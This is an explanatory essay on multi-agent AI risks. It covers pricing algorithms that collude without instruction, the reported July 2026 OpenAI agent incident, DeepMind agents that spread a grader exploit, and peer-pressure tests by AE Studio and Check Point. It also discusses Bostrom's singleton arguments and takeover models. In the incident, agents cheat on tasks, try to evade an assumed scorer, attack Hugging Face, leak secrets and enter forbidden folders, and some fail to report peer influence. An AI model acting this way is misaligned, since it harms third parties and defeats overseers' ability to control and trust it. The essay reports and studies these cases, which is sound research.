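The pause broke the feedback loop between falling prices and further sales. It began after the price fell by 12.75 points, or about 1 percent, in roughly half a second, according to testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2010). During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not carry them out (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011), so new offers to buy could build up without a falling price triggering more sales.

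A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading after a sharp price movement. Delay makes a fast-growing harm difficult to correct, and a halt stops the growth while people learn what is happening. Programs can do a lot in five seconds, but most people need longer to understand the situation. Within weeks of the crash, the SEC approved a trial rule that gave them more time. If a large company's share price moved by 10 percent in five minutes, trading in its shares stopped everywhere in the United States for five minutes. Chilton had called for such "deep breath mechanisms" after the preliminary inquiry.

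A trading pause works better when it applies everywhere. Buyers returned after the whole E-Mini market paused, but trading firms that paused separately left everyone else with fewer buyers. For this reason the exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), urged regulators to require uniform price limits and similar pauses in all share markets.

Circuit breakers can also fail. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that ended trading for the day once a major share index fell 7 percent. It ended trading early twice in four days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and regulators then suspended the rule. American exchanges have kept their circuit breakers, which halted all share trading four times in March 2020.

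A circuit breaker responds to sudden movement, so it can't protect customers from prices that are steady but too high.

### How sellers can avoid competing without an agreement

"Algorithmic collusion" has several meanings (American Antitrust Institute, 2025). In the autonomous kind, pricing programs learn to avoid competition without anyone telling them to.

Two gas stations face each other across a road. Each pays $2 for a unit of fuel and sells 14 − 2p + q units a day, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. If each station sets the price that maximizes its own profit, given the other's price, both charge $6. If one company owned both stations, it would charge $8 at both. The table shows the first station's daily profit at these two prices.

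| | Rival charges $8 | Rival charges $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Station charges $8 | $36 | $24 |
| Station charges $6 | $40 | $32 |

On any single day, a station earns more at $6, whatever its rival does. But suppose each station charges $8 until the other undercuts it, then charges $6 forever. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. Keeping the price high pays when

36/(1 − δ) ≥ 40 + 32δ/(1 − δ)

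which is true when δ is at least one-half. Neither owner has to speak to the other, but each has to notice a price cut. If the rival took two days to react, δ would have to be at least 0.71. Programs that check prices every few minutes make undercutting less profitable, because a rival can respond almost at once.

A program can arrive at this strategy by trial and error. The method that economists have studied most is Q-learning. The program keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from charging price p in situation s, where s might be the prices both stations charged yesterday. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each sale period it updates the table:

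Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, p) + α·(profit + δ·max Q(s′, p′))

Here s′ is the new situation, p′ stands for the prices available next time, and α is the weight given to the latest result. If δ is 0.9 and the rival punishes any price cut forever, the estimate for $8 will settle near 360 and the one for $6 near 328, so the program will keep charging $8. Its instructions contain nothing about the rival's profit or an agreement.

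### Evidence from simulations and gas stations

Emilio Calvano and three other economists showed in 2020 that pricing programs can keep prices above the competitive level. In their simulated market, two Q-learning programs earned most of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made compared with competing firms. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This suggests that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, rather than just failed to find the competitive price.

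But they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and few firms could run that many. Results like this also depend on the design. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that stability depends on the timing of decisions and on what the programs can observe. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports other economists' finding that small changes in how a program experiments can alter the outcome.

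The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to gas stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behavior. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, so the economists used adoption by a station's parent brand to help isolate the software's effect. In the 2020 version of the study, they found that where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28 percent if both did. In the 2021 version, they found that stations without local competitors gained nothing. We would expect this pattern if the software weakened competition, since software that only predicted demand better should have helped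 local monopolies too.

The margin is only part of the price. If a station keeps 8 cents of every liter it sells for €1.40, a 28 percent higher margin adds about 2 cents, or 1.6 percent, to the price. The study also can't show what the programs did. They may have learned to punish undercutting, or each may have responded so quickly that undercutting stopped being worthwhile. Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov, conclude that adoption "may have softened competition".

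### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first posted in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that when a few language models competed as sellers, they quickly reached prices above the competitive level, without needing hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. Seemingly harmless phrases in the models' instructions changed how high the prices went. The researchers' tests suggest that the models kept prices high partly to avoid a price war.

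Keppo and colleagues tested whether this would last if sellers differed, as real firms do. Their sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, a model whose parameters are public. Each saw its own price, sales and profit, but not the formula for demand. The researchers instructed patient sellers to maximize profit over a long period and short-sighted ones to consider only the present.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
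|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Most kinds of difference between sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Adding competitors lowered prices only once there were four. When a Q-learning program competed with a language model, the two never settled into stable cooperation, but their prices still ended up somewhat high.

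These experiments leave out much of what limits prices in practice, such as new competitors and customers who stop buying. Language models can also compete too hard. In *Agent Bazaar*, firms run by one model cut prices until most went bankrupt. Keppo and colleagues note that companies have used language models for pricing too recently for anyone to study the effects on a large scale. So the results show that these systems can keep prices high without being told to, but not how often they will. Keppo and colleagues also found that explicit instructions to avoid collusion changed the behavior of another model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, so wording may be part of the solution too.

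Besides raising prices, automated systems can divide a market among themselves. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models with memory each specialized in some of the products, without exchanging messages.

### When many firms rely on the same model

Differences between sellers would disappear if they all bought the same software. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) argue that sellers who use the same language model share its pricing tendencies, which can keep prices high if the model's developer rarely retrains it.

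A shared model can also make firms fail together. Suppose ten banks each use a program that has a 1 percent chance each day of misreading the news and selling everything. If the programs fail independently, the chance that all ten sell on the same day is 1 in 100 billion billion. If all ten use the same program and receive the same news, it is 1 in 100. The average number of banks that sell is the same in both cases, so testing one bank at a time would miss the difference.

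Firms that appear independent may share a model without knowing it, because developers build many products on a few large models. Hammond and colleagues warn that these products can inherit the same biases and security flaws. They cite a simulation in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million AI agents. The number of steps needed to infect the network grew with the logarithm of its size, so a network twice as large would take only slightly longer to infect.

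In 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75 percent of responding firms already used AI, and the three largest suppliers of models accounted for 44 percent of the suppliers they named, up from 18 percent in 2022. No one has yet traced a financial crash to a shared language model, but faults in ordinary shared software have disrupted many firms at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, including some at banks and airlines.

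Requiring every firm to use a different model would reduce correlated failure and some kinds of collusion, but it could make miscoordination worse. In Hammond and colleagues' experiment, emergency vehicles got through most often when the models had not learned different rules. Variety helps when one firm's mistake can offset another's, but common rules work better when everyone has to act the same way.

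### What existing market rules cover

Market rules work best against sudden crashes. Regulators halt trading, cancel absurd trades, and require American brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. These controls don't depend on why a program behaved as it did.

Rules against market manipulation often depend on intent. American law, for example, bans spoofing, which it defines as placing an order with the intention of cancelling it. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulated trading program that learned to distort a financial benchmark because this raised its profit. If a real program did that without its owner's knowledge, prosecutors might have trouble proving that anyone intended it.

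Competition law has a similar gap. It mainly forbids agreements, so two gas stations whose programs separately learn to keep prices high may not be breaking the law. Authorities can act when firms share private information through a common supplier, as the US Justice Department did against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues' results support limits on such sharing, since unequal data lowered prices in their experiment. The results also suggest that merger officials should ask whether a deal would make companies' pricing goals more alike. But rivals can often see each other's prices without sharing anything. German gas stations must report price changes to a public database, which helps drivers find cheap fuel and helps pricing programs detect undercutting.

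To reduce the risk of correlated failure, the European Union and Britain have let regulators oversee financial firms' most important technology suppliers since 2025. The rules deal mainly with outages and cyberattacks, so regulators may not detect a model that works as advertised but leads many banks to make the same bad trade. To find such a model, they would have to test several banks' systems on the same imaginary crisis and compare the decisions. The Bank of England ran a similar exercise with about 50 financial firms in 2023 and 2024, but it did not focus on AI.

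## Can many AI agents act together when nobody directs them?

Trading programs can jointly cause a market crash without cooperating. The employees of a firm do cooperate, which gives the firm abilities that none of them has alone. For example, an aircraft maker regularly delivers airliners that no single employee could build.

A firm can also do something that none of its members thinks it should. Suppose three directors agree that their firm should launch a product only if it is legal, customers will buy it and the factory can make it. Each doubts one of these conditions.

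| | Is it legal? | Will it sell? | Can the factory make it? | Should the firm launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Emil | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Farah | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the launch itself, all three vote against it. If they vote on the three questions separately, each passes two to one, and the firm launches a product that every director considers a mistake. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss puzzles of this kind in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that a firm can have judgments and aims that differ from those of its members, and that if it acts on them consistently, it can count as an agent even without feelings.

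Managers, contracts and courts hold a firm together. Until recently, the question of whether AI agents could form a similar organization without them was mostly theoretical.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which can do everything people can. They call such a network a patchwork AGI, and its abilities would come from division of labor. For example, four agents could produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One might ask a second to search for company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyze them, then write up the results.

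For this to happen on a large scale, the agents need different strengths, which they can get from different tools, training or instructions. They also need to find one another and exchange work, so Tomašev and colleagues think that shared communication standards may matter as much as better models. Connecting agents has to be easy, because companies will link very few of them if each link takes weeks of engineering. The network also needs some way to send each task to the right agent. A better program for assigning tasks could quite suddenly turn a loose network into a patchwork AGI, though agents might also manage without such a program by buying skills from each other.

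Finally, specialists have to remain worth using. Tomašev and colleagues expect this because the best models are too expensive for most tasks. But they also relied on the limits of single models, whose time horizon for software work was mostly below three hours, meaning that they succeeded less than half the time on tasks that take a person longer than that. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Specialists are less useful when one model can do nearly everything, although many copies of that model could still share a job that is too big for one.

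Passing work between agents also creates errors. If a job has 20 steps and each goes right 95 percent of the time, the job succeeds only 36 percent of the time. Checks that catch nine out of ten errors raise that to about 90 percent. Groups of agents also lose information. *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which groups running on most models made the right choice in only 17 to 36 percent of rounds, while a single agent with all the information was right nearly every time. Groups running on the strongest model, Mythos 5, reached about 85 percent, so this obstacle may be shrinking.

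People might not notice when a patchwork AGI appeared, because no single model would pass a test for it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do but no member can do alone, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They would still call a network that included people a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs.

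They were writing about future networks. Seven months later, agents at OpenAI organized themselves to solve a much narrower problem.

### The July 2026 incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents given those programs began looking for ways to cheat.

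On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found that it could leave notes that other agents would see, and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages on this improvised board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, the main first-hand account by outsiders. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety.

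With no person directing them, the agents soon began directing one another. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer divided the work into projects and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that could be traced to the newcomer. Agents with identical tasks formed teams. The agents also adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's work, but these sometimes failed and conflicts broke out.

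Much of this effort was unnecessary. The agents worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task. But they thought an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating, so they spent days trying to get around it. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

Wijk and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. The agents seem to have joined mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), this was the most common motive in their written reasoning, though some also hoped to find solutions to specific tasks or gain access to shared computers. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but went ahead because they thought the board's research would be useful and were generally inclined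 to help their peers.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. But at least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, and another, which had played a leading part in the attack, vetoed a plan to trick people.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down. Activity then fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, so the incident doesn't show whether the group could have replaced its coordinators.

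OpenAI's agents have also organized themselves elsewhere. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, documents about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents used the wiki to ask for answers and pool their results for a timed task that involved looking things up on the web. Activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI employees found out. The agents' reasoning is not public, so their motives are harder to judge than in the Hugging Face case.

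### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven questions they had agreed on with the company. The questions covered events from 26 June to 13 July. They did not cover whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they mark.

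About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated after the incident, so the investigators couldn't run experiments on it. They had most of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. This was far more text than three people could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent of the agents. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that Sol may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

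They also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change. The number of messages is therefore much more certain than the reasons for them.

### When do agents cooperate?

Experiments let researchers change one condition at a time, which is impossible after an accident. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues designed the fishery test that Hammond and colleagues cite. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. The agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, but if each takes 15, the lake is empty by the second month. Piatti and colleagues found in 2024 that agents managed the lake better when they could talk to each other, and also when a prompt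 asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

More capable models don't always cooperate better. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), some of the same researchers found that models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, often contributed less to a common fund than models that don't. In *AI agents engage in theft, intimidation, and societal collapse*, Desmarais describes five simulated worlds, each with ten agents, that the company Emergence AI ran for over two weeks. Agents in all five broke rules against theft and intimidation.

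The agents in these experiments cooperated badly, while OpenAI's agents were good at helping each other cheat. One likely reason is that only one boat can sell a given fish, but any number of agents can use the same cheat, so an agent usually lost nothing by sharing what it knew on the message board.

A cheat also spread in a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents, all copies of the same Gemini model. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, DeepMind gave them 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a flaw in the grading software, and within 27 minutes agents had used fake proofs to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved. The technology site tbreak reports that 9 percent of the agents spread the cheat and another 5 percent started out honest but gave in, while 24 percent refused and organized opposition. The other 62 percent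 kept working without noticing. In a passage that Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 472*, DeepMind says that both the cheating and the opposition arose without outside intervention.

AE Studio, an American company, tested peer pressure more directly in an experiment that became public in November 2026. It gave nine coding agents a faulty pricing program to repair and a token, a kind of password, to keep secret. On a forum, 24 other agents offered the solution, but only to agents that first posted the token and ran an untrusted setup script. The table's results for leftover notes come from a social media post quoted in ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026), and the other results come from TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*.

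| What the agent found | Revealed the token | Ran the script |
|---|---|---|
| A forum with 24 active agents (181 trials) | 15% | 24% |
| A forum with only their leftover notes (49 trials) | 6% | 10% |
| An ordinary help forum | 2% | 0% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows measures peer pressure only if agents in the ordinary forum were also asked to reveal the token and run the script. Otherwise, agents may have been more likely to reveal a secret just because someone asked for it. The middle row suggests that live replies mattered, but it rests on only three agents that revealed the token and five that ran the script.

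Agents also ran the script more often under the pressure of a threat. When AE Studio told agents that it would replace them if they failed, 34 percent ran it, compared with 19 percent of agents that faced no threat. Results varied greatly between models. According to Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, each of the nine agents ran on a different model, and most of the leaks came from DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials.

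### A collective aim, many copies or imitation?

At least three explanations could account for why OpenAI's agents worked together, and each leads to different predictions. The agents may have developed an aim as a group, they may have been near-identical programs pursuing the same kind of score, or they may have imitated one another, as people do when they follow a crowd.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
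|---|---|
| A collective aim | Agents with a good chance of passing would give it up for the group |
| Many copies pursuing the same score | Agents would share whatever helps them all, and sacrifices would come mainly from those with little to lose |
| Imitation | Agents would follow their peers even when this gained them nothing |

Morris, who studies how human groups form shared norms, favors the view that the agents have something like a collective aim. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, calls them a tribe rather than a swarm. Members of a swarm react to their neighbors, as birds in a flock do, but he points out that these agents also made sacrifices for the group and created identity badges to keep out impostors. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher interviewed in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, compares a swarm of agents to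 a beehive and suggests that it may be better to think of it as a single mind.

The strongest evidence for this view is that some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. Mother Jones quotes one that reasoned "We should obey collective" and, after some delay, took part in an experiment that would make it fail. But many of the agents had little to lose, because recruiters looked for ones that had nearly used up their budgets or thought the scorer would fail them anyway.

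Suppose that an experiment costs an agent its own chance of passing, q, and on average allows five other agents to pass. If the agent values another agent's success at w times its own, it should volunteer when

5w > q

If q is 1 percent, w only has to exceed 0.002, so a very slight inclination to help is enough, but if q is 90 percent, w has to exceed 0.18. These values are invented, but they suggest testing whether agents with an excellent chance of passing also volunteer. If they did, that would be much better evidence of a collective aim.

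The agents also didn't have to learn to cooperate from scratch, because language models learn from a great deal of human writing about teamwork. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that in some cases the company had trained the agents to collaborate.

The agents worked mostly on a cheat that any of them could use, which fits the idea that they were copies pursuing the same score. Being copies may also explain why they could immediately understand very short messages from one another. *AI AgentTrust & Governance* describes another Anthropic test in which 18 of 30 agents gave their branches of a coding project the same name without consulting each other. But copies don't always behave alike. DeepMind's agents were all the same model, and more of them fought the cheating than joined in.

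Imitation could explain why so many agents joined the attack so quickly. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa quotes one of OpenAI's agents as reasoning: "However, task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The security company Check Point, where Laurmaa works, tested this effect on an agent that needed a file from a forbidden folder for its report. The agent read updates from ten scripted teammates. It opened the folder in 44 percent of runs when no teammate broke the rule and in 98 percent when eight did. When teammates only argued for breaking the rule, the agent opened the folder less often than usual.

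AI agents may conform even when they have nothing to gain. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes a study in which each of 50 agents started with one of two random letters and could see what the others had chosen. When the agents ran on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, all 50 eventually agreed, though nobody had asked them to. Still, some of the apparent imitation at OpenAI may have been a sensible response to news. Participation in the attack rose from about 20 percent of the agents on the board to more than 90 percent after one agent confirmed that a method worked.

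A group could also acquire an aim through the way its agents operate. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, explains that an agent repeatedly prompts a language model for its next step, each time including a description of what has happened so far. Once the agent reads a message board, the posts become part of that description. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that the board may have led agents to see themselves as members of a collective, which would be easier among copies of one model. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident*, OpenAI's own report found that the board changed some agents' reasoning and made them more willing to take risks.

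The shared score best explains what the agents worked on, and imitation helps explain how they joined. Neither explanation requires a collective aim, but the investigators couldn't rule one out without rerunning the experiment on the same model. The agents' motives also don't settle whether the group was an agent in List and Pettit's sense. As baronca points out in *AI: the swarm is here*, a group can remember and solve problems without a single center of experience. The board gave these agents a shared memory and a way to divide up work, so the group could have acted much like a firm even if every member cared only about its own score.

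### Why testing one model at a time is not enough

A behavior that is rare in a single agent can become common in a group. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would find a cheat and tell the others about it. A developer who tests the model 100 times, one agent at a time, has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing this. If the developer then runs 10,000 agents that can communicate, at least one will almost certainly find the cheat and share it, and the rest can use it without finding it themselves.

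If imitation is the main cause, more solo tests won't help much, because the behavior depends on what an agent's peers do. Testers would have to place the model among agents that are already breaking rules, as AE Studio and Check Point did. They also couldn't rely on the model to report its peers' influence, since Check Point's agent never mentioned a teammate as a reason in more than 400 violations. In AE Studio's tests, only 8 of the 43 agents that revealed the token told their users unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked. These figures must come from a larger set of runs than the 181 trials. If agents can develop a collective aim, testers would need to watch whole groups for days, since the aim might not be there at the start.

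Tests of single models remain useful, because a group of models as firm as GPT-6.1-Sol would presumably be harder to corrupt. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, agree that training safe agents is essential but argue that safety also depends on the environment agents share. They fear that agents will face the same selection pressure as competing firms. In their example, a hundred fishing boats receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten fish anyway and bring home a full catch, so fewer captains will turn back next time unless someone penalizes the ten. Bariach and Law call a population of agents an "unruly swarm" if aligning its members one at a time doesn't make the group's behavior predictable.

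The July incident supports their emphasis on the environment. Impossible tasks gave OpenAI's agents a reason to cheat, and a shared space let them do it together. But in the harbor they describe, agents compete and have different values, whereas nearly all of OpenAI's agents ran on one model and helped each other. More cooperation would have made the problem worse, as it does when shops collude.

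DeepMind gave the agents in its study a way to report bugs and grievances, but Clark notes that nobody was actively monitoring it. About a quarter of the agents opposed the cheating, but their complaints could not alert anyone who might have stopped it.

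## Would one dominant authority or AI system be safer?

No one has the kind of authority over the world's states, companies and AI systems that DeepMind had over its agents. Bostrom has argued that people may one day have to create such an authority, which he calls a singleton, because some dangers will persist as long as rivals make their own decisions.

### Bostrom's case against open competition

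Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines two futures in which competition keeps favoring whoever grows fastest. In one, people copy their minds onto computers, and the copies save effort by buying skills from specialists, starting with arithmetic, then language, and finally the ability to run their own lives. More efficient rivals crowd out the copies that keep their own skills. The economy could end up full of brilliant software with nobody conscious to enjoy the results. In the other future, workers are still conscious but do nothing except dull work, because anyone who spends time on music or friendship falls behind.

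Bostrom thinks nobody has good grounds for ruling out either outcome, though he doesn't predict them. People who foresaw either one could try to keep ruthless competitors from appearing. That might require a static society without experiments, and some people are already willing to give up all their leisure to get ahead. Bostrom prefers to change the incentives. A government could tax the outsourcing of skills and subsidize the kinds of life that people value.

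He doubts that a free market would protect those kinds of life by itself. Powerful competitors might seize other people's property or get laws changed in their favor. People who value leisure might have children who don't. And everyone might want such people to exist in the future but leave the cost of ensuring it to somebody else.

A country that adopted the tax alone would face the same pressure to drop it as a country that alone required rest breaks for truck drivers. It might drop the tax early because it expected to lose. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep the policy, since it would have no outside rivals.

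In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton much more broadly than a world government. A singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A world democracy, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine could all qualify. So could a moral code whose followers favored one another, if it spread to everyone and coordinated their actions. In the 2004 paper, he also counts a stable alliance of leading powers.

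When "singleton" is defined this broadly, the claim that only a singleton can restrain competition means little more than that the restraint must apply everywhere and last. That is plausible, but it gives no reason to prefer one ruler to an alliance. A country with costly policies may also fall behind its rivals without losing its independence. France has long spent a larger share of its output on public social programs than the United States has, and competition has not forced it to stop. Bostrom could reply that a few decades is too short a time to prove much, and that selection would work much faster among workers who could copy themselves.

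### A technology that anyone could misuse

Bostrom's other argument, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), is about sudden destruction. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

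Nuclear weapons were a gray ball partly because each one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could build a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His argument for such cases has five steps:

1. Some future technology may let one person or a small group cause mass destruction cheaply.
2. Human motives vary so much that a few people would use it even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would, which means over 8,000 people worldwide.
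3. Punishment would not deter them. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, because other scientists would rediscover it, and they could not remove every piece of glass and metal.
4. The police would therefore have to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack while someone was preparing it.
5. A country that refused to do this would endanger all the others, so something would have to make every country take part.

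To illustrate the fourth step, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. Software monitors the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of the world's output.

Even very good policing might not be enough. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9 percent of them, eight would still succeed. If the software also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 innocent people worldwide, officers would have to deal with about 8 million false alarms.

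Bostrom leaves open whether there is a "black ball", a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invents it, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there isn't. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom also says he is not weighing the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, so his paper is not an overall case for either.

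Universal surveillance addresses only some of the dangers Bostrom describes. Preventing two of them would require states to cooperate, but not to constantly monitor everyone. In one scenario, a few states could each win a nuclear war by striking first. Watching private citizens would do little to prevent that, and Bostrom notes that governments with strong control at home have fought the bloodiest wars. In the other, global warming is much worse than it really is, and millions of small polluters together cause a disaster. Authorities could penalize polluters afterward, and it would not matter much if a few escaped.

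Limiting access can also provide partial protection. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. The case for watching everyone is strongest when the ingredients needed to cause harm are already widely available.

Bostrom adds that governments might have to build the surveillance system in advance, because a dangerous discovery could leave them only days or hours to respond. He suggests they could keep it mostly switched off until it was needed. But people would be accepting a greater risk of tyranny now to guard against a technology that might never exist.

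### If the ruler goes wrong

Bostrom himself states the main objection to a singleton: "All the eggs are in one basket." When one state adopts ruinous policies, its neighbors may overtake it, its people may leave, and those who stay can see that others live better. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and many who remained watched West German television. Under a bad world government, people would have nowhere to go and no better-run country to copy.

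Suppose a decent government has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny with neighbors has a 5 percent chance each year of ending. In the long run, the country would spend about a sixth of its time under tyranny. But if a tyranny has no neighbors and can never end, the chance that one has begun is 63 percent after a century and 99 percent after about 460 years.

A well-designed singleton might be much more stable. If its risk of becoming a permanent tyranny were 0.01 percent a year, the risk over a century would be only about 1 percent. But nobody has ever run a world government, so there is no record from which to estimate that risk. The power to run one would also attract people who wanted to abuse it, and they could use the government's surveillance to stop opponents from organizing.

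A dominant AI system could make a mistake permanent without any malice. Suppose it aimed to maximize recorded health and did so partly by discouraging sick people from seeing a doctor. If several systems were in charge of different regions, people could compare results and replace the worst system. Under a single system that could prevent any threat to its rule, they might never discover the error, or might discover it and be unable to correct it.

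Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself. People could then compare different ways of living and perhaps move between them, but only as long as the singleton allowed it. He also warns that trying to create a singleton by force could be very dangerous while other powers were strong enough to resist.

### Are several AI systems safer than one?

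In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare a unipolar world, in which one superintelligent AI system defeats all the others, with a multipolar world, in which several compete and none dominates. They tentatively conclude that a multipolar world is safer for people.

In their main example, each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one system wins, people have a 10 percent chance of a good ruler. If many survive, about 10 percent of them will probably share those values. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

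How much it helps to have many AI systems depends on how many of them need to share human values. If each of 20 independent systems has a 10 percent chance of sharing them, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent, but the chance that at least half do is about 7 in a million. If all 20 come from the same training method and have the same faults, they may all be friendly or all be hostile, and the chance of getting even one friendly system is then only 10 percent.

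Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that AI systems in a multipolar world might fight long wars that harm people. They think a multipolar world is safer only if such wars are unlikely enough.

Most of their paper is about which kind of world to expect. In their simplest model, the first system can disable the second if

attack time < lag + defense time

where the lag is how far the second system is behind the first. Suppose that an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defense takes 20. If the second system is 5 days behind, its defense is ready on day 25 and it survives. If it is 15 days behind, the attack comes 5 days before the defense is ready.

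Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that a defense would take longer than an attack, and that the lag between developers might also last longer than an attack. In their model, either condition would be enough to produce a single winner. A multipolar world may therefore be hard to maintain, even if it is safer. Software that automatically finds and repairs security flaws would help maintain it, as would heavy penalties for a failed attack. Systems that didn't know whether they were ahead would also have more reason to defend themselves than to attack. Having more developers would shorten the lag but make it harder for people to agree not to build such systems at all.

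The model assumes that AI systems seek power and do not bargain with one another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that bargaining would make it more likely that several systems survive. But it could remove much of the safety that rivalry between the systems was supposed to give people.

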